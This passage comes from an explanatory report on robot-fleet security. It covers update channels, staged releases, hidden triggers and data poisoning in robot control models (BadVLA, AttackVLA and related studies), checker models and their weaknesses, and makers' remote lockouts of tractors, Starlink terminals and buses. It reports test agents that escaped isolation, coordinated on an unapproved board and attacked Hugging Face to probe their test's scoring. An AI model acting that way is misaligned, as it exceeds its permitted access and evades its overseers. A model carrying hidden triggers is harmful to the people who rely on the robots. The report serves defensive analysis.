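The direct remedy is a permission check for each robot. The server keeps a list of which robots belong to which login and compares every request with the list before forwarding it. This takes little work and would have limited Azdoufal to his own vacuum cleaner. An alarm that cut off any login reaching more than ten robots would have been a useful second defence. An ordinary customer owns one or two, and Azdoufal was collecting about 12 new ones per second, so the alarm would have cut him off in the first second.

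Neither measure stops someone who steals the login of an employee with a legitimate reason to access many robots. The maker can reduce that risk by letting support staff check the status of many robots but send commands to only a few at a time.

The robot can also do some of the checking. If a home robot obeys only commands signed by its owner's phone, someone who takes over the server can delay or delete commands but cannot forge them. This is harder in a warehouse, where the robots have to take commands from the fleet server. They could still accept commands only from their own operator's server, which would keep a break-in at one warehouse from spreading to the maker's other customers.

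### A faulty file from a trusted supplier

Permission checks don't prevent mistakes by people who have permission. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a small data file to the Windows computers that ran its software. The file was meant to help the software recognise a new method of attack, but it made the software read memory it should not have read. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

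CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Most of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a repair, so someone had to go to each one, start it in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find a recovery key.

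The file came from a legitimate supplier, not an attacker, through the supplier's normal update channel. Customers' computers accepted it because it was genuine. An intruder with the same access to the channel would have reached the same computers and could have done worse than crash them. Makers have also shut down machines remotely on purpose.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. But it sent data files to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to stay behind. A humanoid also receives many files that are not programs, such as maps, speed settings and the robot control model. A maker that tests its programs carefully but sends a new model to the whole fleet overnight would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

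### A crash in a machine that is standing up

A robot vacuum cleaner stops on the floor when its software crashes, but a two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its control loops are running. If the software stops or the motors lose power, it falls within a second or so. If a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 75 centimetres, the fall releases about 440 joules (60 × 9.8 × 0.75), the same as a 60-kilogram sack dropped from that height. This could seriously injure a child or a patient beside it. A humanoid on a wide wheeled base would normally stay upright, although it might drop what it was holding.

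For this reason, cutting the power is a poor way to stop a fleet of walking robots. In a better design, a small separate controller with its own battery lowers the robot into a crouch when the main computer fails. Brakes that lock the joints when the power goes out can help once the robot is in a stable position, but a robot whose knees lock in mid-stride will still topple. The separate controller should not get its software through the ordinary update channel, because one bad update could then disable both the robot and its protection against falling.

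Losing the connection is less serious, and the robot has time to respond. It can put down its load, move out of the way and wait, finishing the stairs first if it is halfway down them. An attacker could exploit this by jamming the Wi-Fi to halt a whole warehouse, but that would be a much smaller problem than robots that keep following commands from a captured server. People nearby also need a stop button on the robot's body that works without any network.

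If a faulty update stopped 100,000 humanoids and a technician needed half an hour to lift, connect and repair each one, fixing them all by hand would take 50,000 hours. Five hundred technicians working 40 hours a week would need two and a half weeks, not counting travel. The maker can avoid most of this work by having each robot keep its previous software and return to it automatically if the new version fails to start.

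### Releasing an update in stages

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small part of the fleet, watches for problems, and continues only if it finds none. With a fleet of 100,000 robots, for example, the maker might update 1,000 on the first day, expand the release to 10,000 a week later, and reach the whole fleet a week after that.

If the update crashes every robot that installs it, the maker loses 1,000 robots instead of 100,000. Rarer faults are harder to detect. If a fault stops one robot in every 1,000, the chance that it stops none of the first 1,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other faults, assuming that robots fail independently and that any failures happen before the next stage begins.

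| How many robots the fault stops | Chance of a failure among the first 1,000 | Chance of a failure among the first 10,000 | Expected failures if all 100,000 install it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every robot | 100% | 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | practically 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 10 |

The method works well against accidents because the faults it misses are mostly those that would stop few robots anyway. In practice it is somewhat weaker than the table suggests. If five robots in every 1,000 break down in an ordinary week, nobody will notice a sixth breakdown. The first 1,000 robots also have to resemble the rest of the fleet, because running them in a laboratory with level floors will not reveal a fault that appears on stairs.

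Now suppose an attacker has put malicious code into the update that does nothing until day 30. The first 1,000 robots work normally for a week, and so do the first 10,000. On day 14 the maker, satisfied that the update is safe, sends it to everyone. On day 30 the attacker controls all 100,000 robots. The early stages could not have shown a failure, however many robots were in them. Longer stages would not solve the problem, since the attacker can choose a later date or have the code wait for a signal.

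The delay still gives people two weeks to examine the update itself. The maker can also run it on a few test robots with their clocks set months ahead, which would expose code that waits for a date but not code that waits for a signal. But an attacker who controls the update channel could skip the stages and send the update to the whole fleet at once. To prevent that, the robots themselves would have to reject any update that had not been public for a set number of days.

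Such a rule would also delay urgent repairs. With the schedule above, the average robot waits about 13 days for an update, and if the update fixes a security flaw, the robot stays exposed while it waits. DJI's first patch left some servers open for only two days, and Azdoufal still got in through them. Makers will therefore want a faster way to send emergency updates, which attackers will also want to use.

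### Updates that need several signatures

Malicious code that stays dormant is easier to stop before release than after. A maker can program its robots to install an update only if, for example, three of five people have signed it, each with a separate key. A thief with one key then can't get an update installed. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The maker can also lose two keys and still release updates.

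As with the two makers in the earlier example, the result depends on the thefts being independent. Five employees who keep their keys on the same office network could lose all of them in one break-in. A 0.1% yearly chance of such a break-in would be about a hundred times the chance of three separate thefts, and would account for nearly all of the remaining risk. Five employees of one company also answer to the same management and the same courts. Giving one or two of the keys to an outside body, perhaps a large customer or an inspection company in another country, would make it harder for one person or government to force an update through. The drawback is that the outsiders could block a legitimate update or be slow to sign an urgent one.

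The signers also have to know what they are signing. If an intruder has altered the computer that turns the maker's source code into the finished update, all five may unknowingly approve the same tampered file. The protection is much stronger if at least two of them build the update from the source code on separate computers and check that the results are identical. Even this check would not have protected CrowdStrike's customers, because the file they received was the one the company had meant to send.

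Signed updates would not have stopped Azdoufal either, since he never changed the robots' software.

### Robots that work without the server

Disconnecting a robot from the server is the surest way to keep a stranger on the server from reaching it. In October 2026 DJI (2026) introduced Local Data Mode for the Romo 2, the successor to Azdoufal's model. The robot connects to the internet once to map the home. The owner can then switch on the mode, and the robot cleans, avoids obstacles and returns to its charger without an internet connection. The owner's phone controls it over Bluetooth, according to Digitec's *DJI Romo 2*.

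The owner presumably loses any feature that needs the cloud, such as checking on the robot from the office, as techAU's *DJI switches on Local Data Mode for ROMO 2* points out. DJI has not published a full list of these features. For now, the mode is available only on the Romo 2, not the original model. T3's *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* reports that future Romo models will also have it.

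A humanoid would lose more by going offline. Its maker could no longer steer it remotely through a difficult task, and a robot control model that runs on the supplier's servers would stop working. A warehouse could keep many of the benefits by running the fleet server on its own premises and making it unreachable from outside. An intruder would then have to break into each warehouse separately. The operator would have to bring in updates by hand, which takes work but lets it wait until other customers have tried a new version.

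Local Data Mode is DJI software that reached the Romo 2 as an update. The owner has to trust that the setting does what the app shows and that DJI will not change it in a later update. A physical switch that cuts power to the robot's radios would not depend on the maker's software.

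## One AI model running many robots

If a robot control model contains an error, or something an intruder hid there, every robot with a copy has it. Turning off a robot's radios does not remove it, because the model is already on board.

### Trained once, copied to every robot

A common kind of robot control model is the vision-language-action model. One of the best known is OpenVLA, which anyone can download. A task can take hundreds of steps. At each step, OpenVLA takes in a camera image and an instruction, such as to put a tin of soup in a basket, and produces seven numbers for a robot arm. Three set how far the hand moves, three set how far it turns, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

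To train such a model, people steer robots through tasks while the maker records the images, the instructions and the movements. A computer then adjusts the model's internal numbers, about seven billion of them in OpenVLA, until the model produces movements close to the recorded ones. Engineers don't write instructions for how to grip a tin, and nobody can tell from these numbers how the model will grip one.

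Having two people build an update separately and compare the results is a weaker safeguard when the update contains an AI model. Comparing two copies of the model shows only that they match, and both copies contain whatever the model learned from a bad training recording.

Training a model is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing, so a maker has a strong incentive to train one model and send it to all its robots through the update channel. It can then collect recordings from those robots, add them to the training data and send out a better version. Customers gain a lot from this. If robots in one warehouse keep dropping a new kind of bin, the maker can correct the fault for customers whose robots have not handled that bin yet.

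An error in the model also affects every robot that runs it. Suppose the model misjudges glossy labels, so that a robot drops one in five of the parcels that have them. Nobody notices at first because hardly anyone uses glossy labels. If a large retailer then switches to them, every robot that handles its parcels will start dropping one in five, and robots of the same make brought in from another site will do the same.

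### Nvidia's model in a Unitree body

A model can also spread to robots from more than one maker. In June 2026 the American chip company Nvidia announced a reference design for a humanoid, a tested combination of parts that others can buy and build on. According to NVIDIA (2026), the body is Unitree's H2 Plus, which is nearly six feet tall and weighs 150 pounds. Sharpa supplies the hands, and Nvidia provides the onboard computer and GR00T, a family of robot control models. Stanford, ETH Zurich, UC San Diego and the research institute Ai2 planned to use the design, which Unitree was to start selling in late 2026. Nvidia showed no physical robot at the launch, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's Isaac Gr00t platform gives researchers access to frontier humanoid robotics*.

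Unitree (2026) promotes the H2 Plus as a "validated starting point" for developers. A laboratory that buys one depends on at least two companies for the robot's behaviour, because Nvidia's model chooses the movements and Unitree's hardware carries them out. Nvidia also promised to support the older G1, in which researchers had repeatedly found security flaws, including flaws in its Bluetooth software that a better model would not fix.

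Nvidia supplies the industry with more than GR00T. IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026) also lists software for recording human demonstrations, two simulators in which robots practise, and middleware. Agility trains its Digit robot in the same two simulators, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). A fault in the simulators could therefore cause Digit and the H2 Plus to learn the same bad habit, even though one is made by an American company and the other by a Chinese company.

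Sharing a simulator is a much weaker link than sharing a model, because a hidden trigger in GR00T would not reach a robot that runs a different model. Nvidia released GR00T 2 in November. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) names Skild AI, FieldAI, Flexion and others as users of Nvidia's robot technologies. Those technologies include tools as well as models, so the list overstates how many companies would share a flaw in GR00T.

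Nvidia has less control over these robots than DJI had over its vacuum cleaners. GR00T is open, so a laboratory can download a copy, run it on the robot's own computer and keep it whatever Nvidia does later. Nvidia says that researchers also keep control of their data and logs. But the copy contains whatever was in the model when the laboratory downloaded it. The American import ban may keep new Unitree bodies out of the country, but anyone can copy a model file across a border.

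### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is an input that makes a tampered model behave in a way its users did not intend. It can be an ordinary object in front of the camera or a phrase in an instruction. The robot works normally without the trigger, so its owner has no reason to look for one.

*Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 96 papers, the last added in June 2026. Eight of the studies it tabulates tamper with a model or with what it learns from, and it rates all eight high in both effectiveness and stealth. These ratings are rough, because each study used its own tests. Seven of the eight attacks require access to the model's internals or its training. An employee or an outside company that trains models for hire has that access, but a passer-by does not.

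*BadVLA* (2025), one of the eight, reports tests of a tampered OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The triggers were a coloured patch in the image, a red mug and a red stick. The simulated arm nearly always failed when the mug was in view, but did its tasks almost as well as before the tampering when the mug was out of sight.

Customers who buy a model usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on recordings from their own sites. This might be expected to remove a trigger. *BadVLA* claims its triggers survive fine-tuning, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Inject Once Survive Later* that the *BadVLA* attack scored only 31.7% on their measure after fine-tuning on clean data. They then hid a trigger in the parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes, and it scored 95.3%. They had an interest in making the older method look weak, but their own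 trigger's score doesn't depend on that comparison.

Zhou and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3, using everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers. The table gives average success rates at the robot's proper tasks.

| Test | Untampered model, no trigger | Tampered model, no trigger | Tampered model, trigger in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *BadVLA*, simulated arm, mug | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.3% |
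| Zhou and colleagues, simulated arm, after fine-tuning | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, real arm, after fine-tuning | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% |

In every row the tampering costs a point or so of normal performance, far too little for an owner to notice.

Zhou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79.8% on the real arm. They calculate this by multiplying the relative drop in success when the trigger appears by the share of normal performance the tampered model keeps, so it is not the share of attempts in which the trigger worked. In the task of knocking over an object, for instance, the tampered arm succeeded 44% of the time without the trigger and 8% with it, while the untampered arm succeeded 46% and 45% of the time. The attack success rate for this task is therefore (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or 78.6%.

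Sabotage is hard to spot because the untampered arm also failed about 71% of the time. The tampered arm failed in about 72% of attempts without the trigger and 95% with it, so a single failure is weak evidence of tampering. People would notice the trigger's effect sooner in a reliable robot, but they would also trust that robot with more dangerous work.

### Triggers that choose the task

Making robots fail could shut down a warehouse, but someone who wants to use the robots has to make them do a particular thing, which is harder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, altered 4% of the training examples so that an object and a code phrase together would make the robot carry out a different task. In simulation, this worked in an average of 58.4% of attempts across three models, with results ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the model and tasks.

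Researchers repeated the test on a real Franka arm, with a blue cube as the object. One tampered model made the arm put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and another made it put the chicken on a plate. The arm did the attacker's task half the time and still succeeded at 60% of its normal tasks. This is stronger evidence that an attacker can direct a robot than a simple failure would be, because an arm is unlikely to put chicken in a bin by accident. However, the test covered only one arm at one table.

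*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting triggers while a robot is running, illustrates why bystanders might miss such an attack. A simulated robot told to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket instead picks up and carries a "toxic box". Its movements stay orderly, so anyone who did not know the instruction would think it was working normally.

A trigger object affects only the robots that see it, so an attacker would have to get a blue cube into every building. With a trigger phrase, the attacker could reach the whole fleet through an instruction from its server. Li and colleagues found that in simulation a phrase alone worked 66.7% of the time and an object alone 46.2%. Anyone who can send instructions to the whole fleet already has a great deal of control, but a trigger would add secrecy, because the order would look harmless in the log. In principle, the same method could make a model loyal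 to one person without its owner's knowledge.

Training on recordings from the whole fleet may give an attacker another way to compromise it. In the earlier example of 10,000 robots with independent weaknesses, the owner lost about 100 a year and the rest were unaffected. If every robot contributes equally to the training data, the 100 captured robots supply 1% of it, and the next model goes to all 10,000. Li and colleagues' attack on OpenVLA still succeeded 61% of the time when they altered only 2% of the examples. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) succeeded in simulation with only 1% of the examples altered, but they also controlled how the model learned from the data, which someone with 100 captured robots would not.

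Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), likewise warns that a few mislabelled recordings in a very large collection can be enough. Nobody has shown this with a real fleet. Makers probably discard many recordings before training, and the same small share of mislabelled recordings may have a different effect in a huge collection than in a small one. A maker can cheaply reduce the danger by limiting how much any one customer's robots contribute and recording where each recording came from.

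### Agents that attacked Hugging Face together

So far an attacker has had to prepare the model, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that copies of a model can also act together without being told to. The incident involved software agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer and choose their own next steps. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models. Nvidia had named that site as one of two places where it would publish its software for the G1.

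In August 2026, METR, which tests advanced AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

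OpenAI had asked the agents to do a test, not to organise themselves or attack Hugging Face. They had similar abilities and the same goal, and having somewhere to leave messages was apparently enough for about 700 of the 1,200 to cooperate. The other 500 or so did not take part, so agents from one company do not all do the same thing at the same time. But this offers the owner of a robot fleet little reassurance, because well over half of the agents did take part.

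The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. This took a week even though OpenAI had expert staff and full access to the agents' computers. A warehouse manager who monitors robots through a task list on a screen would have less evidence to work from.

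The agents are only partly comparable to robots. They were good at breaking into computers, and the test gave them a reason to try. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers to control a robot arm, and can't write a message to another robot or reason about how it is being scored. Robots also have to walk to their destinations in full view, and the H2 Plus's battery lasts only about three hours.

But the gap is closing at the planning level, where makers increasingly use general language models to break a job into steps. A robot with such a planner and a network connection is a software agent that can also act physically. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker compromised one robot in a group controlled by language models, and the group then took coordinated unsafe actions. Unlike in the Hugging Face incident, an attacker supplied the intention. Nobody has reported robots organising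 themselves without an attacker. For now, the Hugging Face incident is a reason for makers to test whether their robots can exchange messages outside the approved channels, but it doesn't show that they will.

### A second model as a check

A second model could compare what the robot is about to do with what its operator asked for, and stop the robot if the two don't match. Li and colleagues tested a simple version, in which a separate language model checked each instruction for signs of a trigger. This cut the attack's success rate on OpenVLA from 75% to 55%. The checker processed only the text, so it could not detect the object that was the other half of the trigger. The researchers also tried putting a protective sentence before every instruction, which stopped the attack completely but also kept the robot from completing any normal tasks.

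Checking the proposed action itself should work better. Gong and colleagues describe a checker that compares a robot's commands with the user's original instruction. The checker made it harder for a tampered model to substitute its own commands, but it slowed the robot considerably. A robot that walks one metre a second covers two metres during a two-second check. The checker could review the plan before the robot sets off and leave quick corrections of balance and grip to faster, lower-level software.

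How much a second model helps by checking the first one's plans depends on how independent the two are. Suppose the checker normally catches 90% of bad plans, but there is a 20% chance that it shares the first model's flaw and catches none. On average it then misses 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10%, or 28%, nearly three times the 10% its makers expect. Two models with different names might share a flaw because both descend from GR00T or learned from the same recordings, so a buyer should ask about the training data as well as the brand.

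False alarms limit how strict the checker can be. If 10,000 robots each make 500 plans a day and the checker wrongly stops one plan in a thousand, people have to review 5,000 stoppages a day, and they would soon start approving them without looking.

Gong and colleagues point out that even if a checker blocks a movement, the tampered model stays in place, along with its trigger. Restoring an earlier version of the model helps only if the tampering is recent. Attempts to clean the model have not worked well so far. Zhou and colleagues distorted the camera images and, separately, reset up to a fifth of the model's modules, and their attack still scored above 87%.

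### Limits in the motor controllers

Hard limits on speed and force work whether the model has been tampered with or is wrong, as long as ordinary updates can't change them. This makes them the most dependable protection against violent movements.

The H2 Plus shows how hard it is to set such a limit. Its arm joints can produce up to 120 newton-metres of torque. If the hand is 0.6 metres from the shoulder, a plausible reach for a robot of that height, it can push with 120/0.6 = 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. To hold its rated load of 7 kilograms at that distance, the shoulder needs 7 × 9.8 × 0.6, or about 41 newton-metres, plus enough to hold up the arm. A limit of 60 newton-metres would halve the robot's maximum push and might still let it do its job. A limit of 20 newton-metres would make the robot much safer, but it would be too weak to do much useful work.

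Such limits would not have helped in the fried chicken experiment, because putting chicken in a bin takes no more force than putting it on a plate. Limits on where robots can operate would do more against robots that someone has repurposed. The separate controller that lowers a robot into a crouch after a crash could also do so when the robot leaves the building where it works, though it would need its own way to determine the robot's location. The H2 Plus has an emergency stop on its remote control, which is useful to a researcher with one robot but would be of little use to a guard facing forty.

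### Testing by people outside the company

Outside testers can find faults that a maker has missed or would rather not publish. They are likely to be good at finding ordinary errors, such as the trouble with glossy labels, because they can test the robot on the things it will encounter at work.

Hidden triggers are much harder to find. If a trigger combines one of 1,000 common objects with one of 1,000 phrases, testing all million combinations at a minute each would take one robot arm 694 days. A thousand simulated arms could do it in under 17 hours. But the trigger may work only half the time, so testers would have to repeat each trial, and the attacker may have chosen an object that isn't on the testers' list.

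Testers would do better if they could also see how the maker trained the model, where the recordings came from and who could change them. Gong and colleagues found that robots often lack complete records of this kind, and that many defences rely on access to a model's internals, which closed suppliers do not give. Open models have an advantage here, because anyone can examine a model such as GR00T without asking Nvidia. Attackers can examine it too, and *BadVLA* assumes an attacker who does. On balance, openness probably helps the defenders of a widely used model if some of them are paid to examine it.

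A test result also applies only to the version tested. If a maker retrains its model every month on new recordings from the fleet, last month's certificate covers a model its robots no longer run.

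## Tractors, satellite terminals and buses whose makers kept remote control

A maker that keeps remote access to the machines it sells can interfere with them without a flaw or a hidden trigger, since it already has the access an intruder would have to steal. Makers have built such access into tractors, satellite terminals and buses for years.

Remote access to a machine may allow someone to stop it or to steer it. Stopping means preventing the machine from working, either entirely or only in certain places or above a certain speed. Steering means making it do what the person in control chooses. A single command can stop a machine, but steering it requires sending a stream of instructions or replacing the software.

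### Harvesters that would not start

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership and moved some of the machines 700 miles to Chechnya, but could not use them there because someone had locked them remotely, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. The troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million, and GPS tracking placed the equipment in a Chechen village, according to Farm Equipment (2022).

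CNN relied on a single unnamed source, as DW pointed out, and it is unclear who sent the command. Farm Equipment credits the dealer, Agrotek. The Drive notes that the reports do not name anyone, and that Deere itself can control some functions of its machines wirelessly. It is also unclear how the command reached the harvesters. A GPS receiver only works out its own position, so the harvesters must have been reporting that position to someone, presumably over a mobile data link that could also carry a lock command.

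If the account is right, someone remotely stopped the stolen machines. Nobody claims to have remotely driven a harvester back to Ukraine, although many modern harvesters can follow a line across a field by themselves. To use the machines, the thieves had to break the lock, and CNN's source said they had found consultants in Russia to try.

The machines were probably the dealer's unsold stock, in which case Agrotek had the right to lock them. A farmer who has paid for a tractor is in a weaker position. In 2015 Deere argued to the US Copyright Office that buyers get only a licence to use the tractor's software.

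### Two disputes over Starlink in 2022

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, which is run by Elon Musk, who also runs the humanoid maker Tesla. Ukraine's army uses it to communicate and to pilot drones. A Starlink terminal works only while SpaceX lets it connect, so the company can cut off a single terminal, terminals in a given area or terminals moving faster than a given speed. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, many of them from Poland, the United States and Germany, but supplying them gave these governments no control over the network.

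In the better known of two easily confused incidents from September 2022, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with sea drones. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to extend it, and Isaacson accepted this, according to Snopes (2023). The Washington Post's correction differed slightly, stating that Musk had already disabled the coverage before the attack, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*. Witnesses told the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda that he cut it off during the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP*.

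In all these versions, Musk decided that the drones would not have a connection. He said he feared contributing to a major war, that American sanctions forbade service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn the service on. Snopes asked the US Treasury whether the sanctions applied but had received no reply when it published.

The second incident took place around Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized, which disconnected at least a hundred terminals. One of the three said this happened on 30 September. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed, according to the Reuters investigation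 reprinted in The Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Ukraine later took the town.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The sources are anonymous, but they include people who knew of the order and others who lost their connections near the front, so the shutdown probably happened. The report is much better evidence than the Crimean case that SpaceX has turned off a working service during a battle.

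### The speed cap of 2026

On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection whenever they flew faster than about 100 miles (160 kilometres) an hour. They were using Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides to Ukraine under American government contracts. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry found that drones could again stay connected above 400 kilometres an hour, according to Krasnolutska's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops*. The cap returned in November. By the end of that month it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026).

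Nobody has given a clear account of who ordered the restrictions on Ukraine's access to Starshield. Musk said the American government owned and controlled Starshield, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decisions belonged to Musk under a commercial contract. SpaceX told Ukraine that it was imposing no restrictions and blamed a technical problem. Officials told Reuters the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites sources who attributed the restrictions to Musk.

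These last two accounts could both be true. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered the slowdown after speaking with members of the administration, including President Trump, and that Trump later asked him to end it. According to Mint's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal after week-long disruption*, Musk wrote on 24 October that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using it for lethal drone strikes, and said "that loophole was closed last week". This is close to an admission, although he referred to Starlink, not Starshield.

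Ukraine could do little about the cap. The Journal's report, reprinted in Mint as *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, describes the drawbacks of the alternatives: mobile phone networks are easier to jam, an Israeli satellite service needs specialists present during missions, and switching a drone to another system often means sending it back to its manufacturer. According to Bellini's *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*, the Pentagon's inspector general turned down a request from senators of both parties to investigate the October disruption.

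Whoever set the cap's speed and area could choose which missions Ukraine was able to fly, although the cap did not let anyone steer a Ukrainian drone. Slow drones near the front kept working, while interceptors could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered drones. A partial restriction is also easier to deny than a shutdown. Drone pilots told the Journal that they sometimes reached 125 miles an hour and sometimes lost the connection at low speed, an inconsistency that an ordinary technical fault might also cause.

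### A Chinese bus inside a mountain

In August 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, to block outside signals, and examined what their makers could access. It tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive updates remotely, and Yutong had access to its control systems for updates and diagnostics, according to Fortune (2025).

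That access included the battery and power management systems, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. ScandAsia reports that Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had ever done so. The bus's cameras were not online, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025). Norway had about 850 Yutong buses, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

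Yutong says remote control is technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. Ruter described what the connection could make possible, but much of Yutong's reply is about how the company uses it. If the bus does not enforce the operator's approval, Yutong or an intruder in its network could install updates without it.

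Unlike the Ukrainians, Ruter had a good remedy. The bus's critical systems had few links to its other systems, so Ruter could cut them off from outside connections and check updates before they reached the bus, according to Sustainable Bus's *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*. A bus still carries passengers without an internet connection, but a Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX. A humanoid can likewise keep working offline if its control model runs on its own computer, but not if the model runs on the supplier's servers.

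### From stopping a humanoid to steering it

None of these cases shows a maker steering a machine against its user's wishes. A maker that can stop a humanoid, though, needs little more technically to steer it. On a bus with an ordinary steering column, the driver turns the wheels by hand, so an intruder who gains access to the battery can stop the bus but cannot steer it. Software controls all of a humanoid's movements, so a maker that can replace that software or use the remote-driving system can steer the robot.

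The difference in motive is larger. A company can defend stopping a machine by citing sanctions, safety or its terms of service, and Musk has cited both sanctions and terms of service. Walking a customer's robots out of the building would be much harder to justify. A maker is therefore more likely to misuse a stop command openly, while steering the robots would appeal more to an attacker who does not have to explain it.

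A maker can separate the stop channel from the update channel by sending remote stops only to the small controller that lowers the robot into a crouch. If that controller accepts no other outside command, someone who takes over the stop channel can halt the fleet but cannot steer it. The update channel remains more dangerous and needs stronger protection.

### Why makers should keep some control

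Remote control lets a maker repair machines whose owners would never arrange the repair themselves. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its driver-assistance system and sent the remedy as a software update, though an American regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. By contrast, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a security repair for about 465,000 pacemakers in 2017, each patient had to visit a clinic to get it. This kept anyone from tampering with the pacemakers through a remote update, but it left the flaw in place for patients who didn't go.

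An urgent stop is even harder to organise without a central connection. Suppose a maker learns that a batch of batteries, used in robots at 500 hospitals, can catch fire while charging. With a remote command, it could stop all the robots from charging within a minute. Telephoning every hospital would take ten employees more than eight hours, at ten minutes a call.

The best evidence in favour of central control comes from Starlink, the satellite network that later failed Ukraine. In early 2026 Russian forces were fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones. UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals* describes how SpaceX, at Ukraine's request, began to disconnect every terminal in the country that was not on an approved list. SpaceX also made terminals restart if they moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes. Russia lost access, according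 to TechRadar. The Ukrainian army could not have collected those terminals from behind Russian lines. A stolen humanoid would also be worth disabling remotely, since it may carry floor plans, recordings of patients and a pass to locked rooms.

But these benefits require different powers. A maker needs a stop command for a battery fire and an update channel for a security flaw. It doesn't need to be able to drive a customer's robot without their consent. The owner can hold the power to lock a stolen machine, as the dealer in Melitopol may have done.

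### Local control and the right to repair

Local control means that the owner or operator decides when a robot accepts updates, whom it obeys and when it restarts. The right to repair is the related demand that owners and their chosen mechanics can get the parts, manuals and software needed to fix a machine. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere, alleging that the company forced farmers to use its dealers for repairs by giving only those dealers its full repair software.

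A farmer whose tractor breaks down at harvest mostly cares about the delay and the cost. For control of a fleet, it matters more whether the owner can restart a machine that the maker has locked. Repair software that only reads fault codes would not let the owner do that.

Software that removes any lock would help thieves as well as owners, and the stolen Deere machines taken to Chechnya are a good reason not to publish it. It would be better to give each buyer a secret unlocking code on paper, to be stored away from the machine. A thief who takes only the robot then can't restart it, and a maker in a dispute with the owner can't keep it locked. The code would have done little to protect the Deere machines, because soldiers in the occupied city could have forced the dealer to hand it over.

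When a fleet server moves from the maker's premises to a hospital, the hospital becomes responsible for patching its security flaws and has to be competent to do so. In 2022 the security company Cynerio reported five flaws in the server software of Aethon's TUG, a wheeled robot that carries medicines and linen in hospitals. An attacker could have used the flaws to drive the robots and watch through their cameras.

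### A hospital with 200 humanoids

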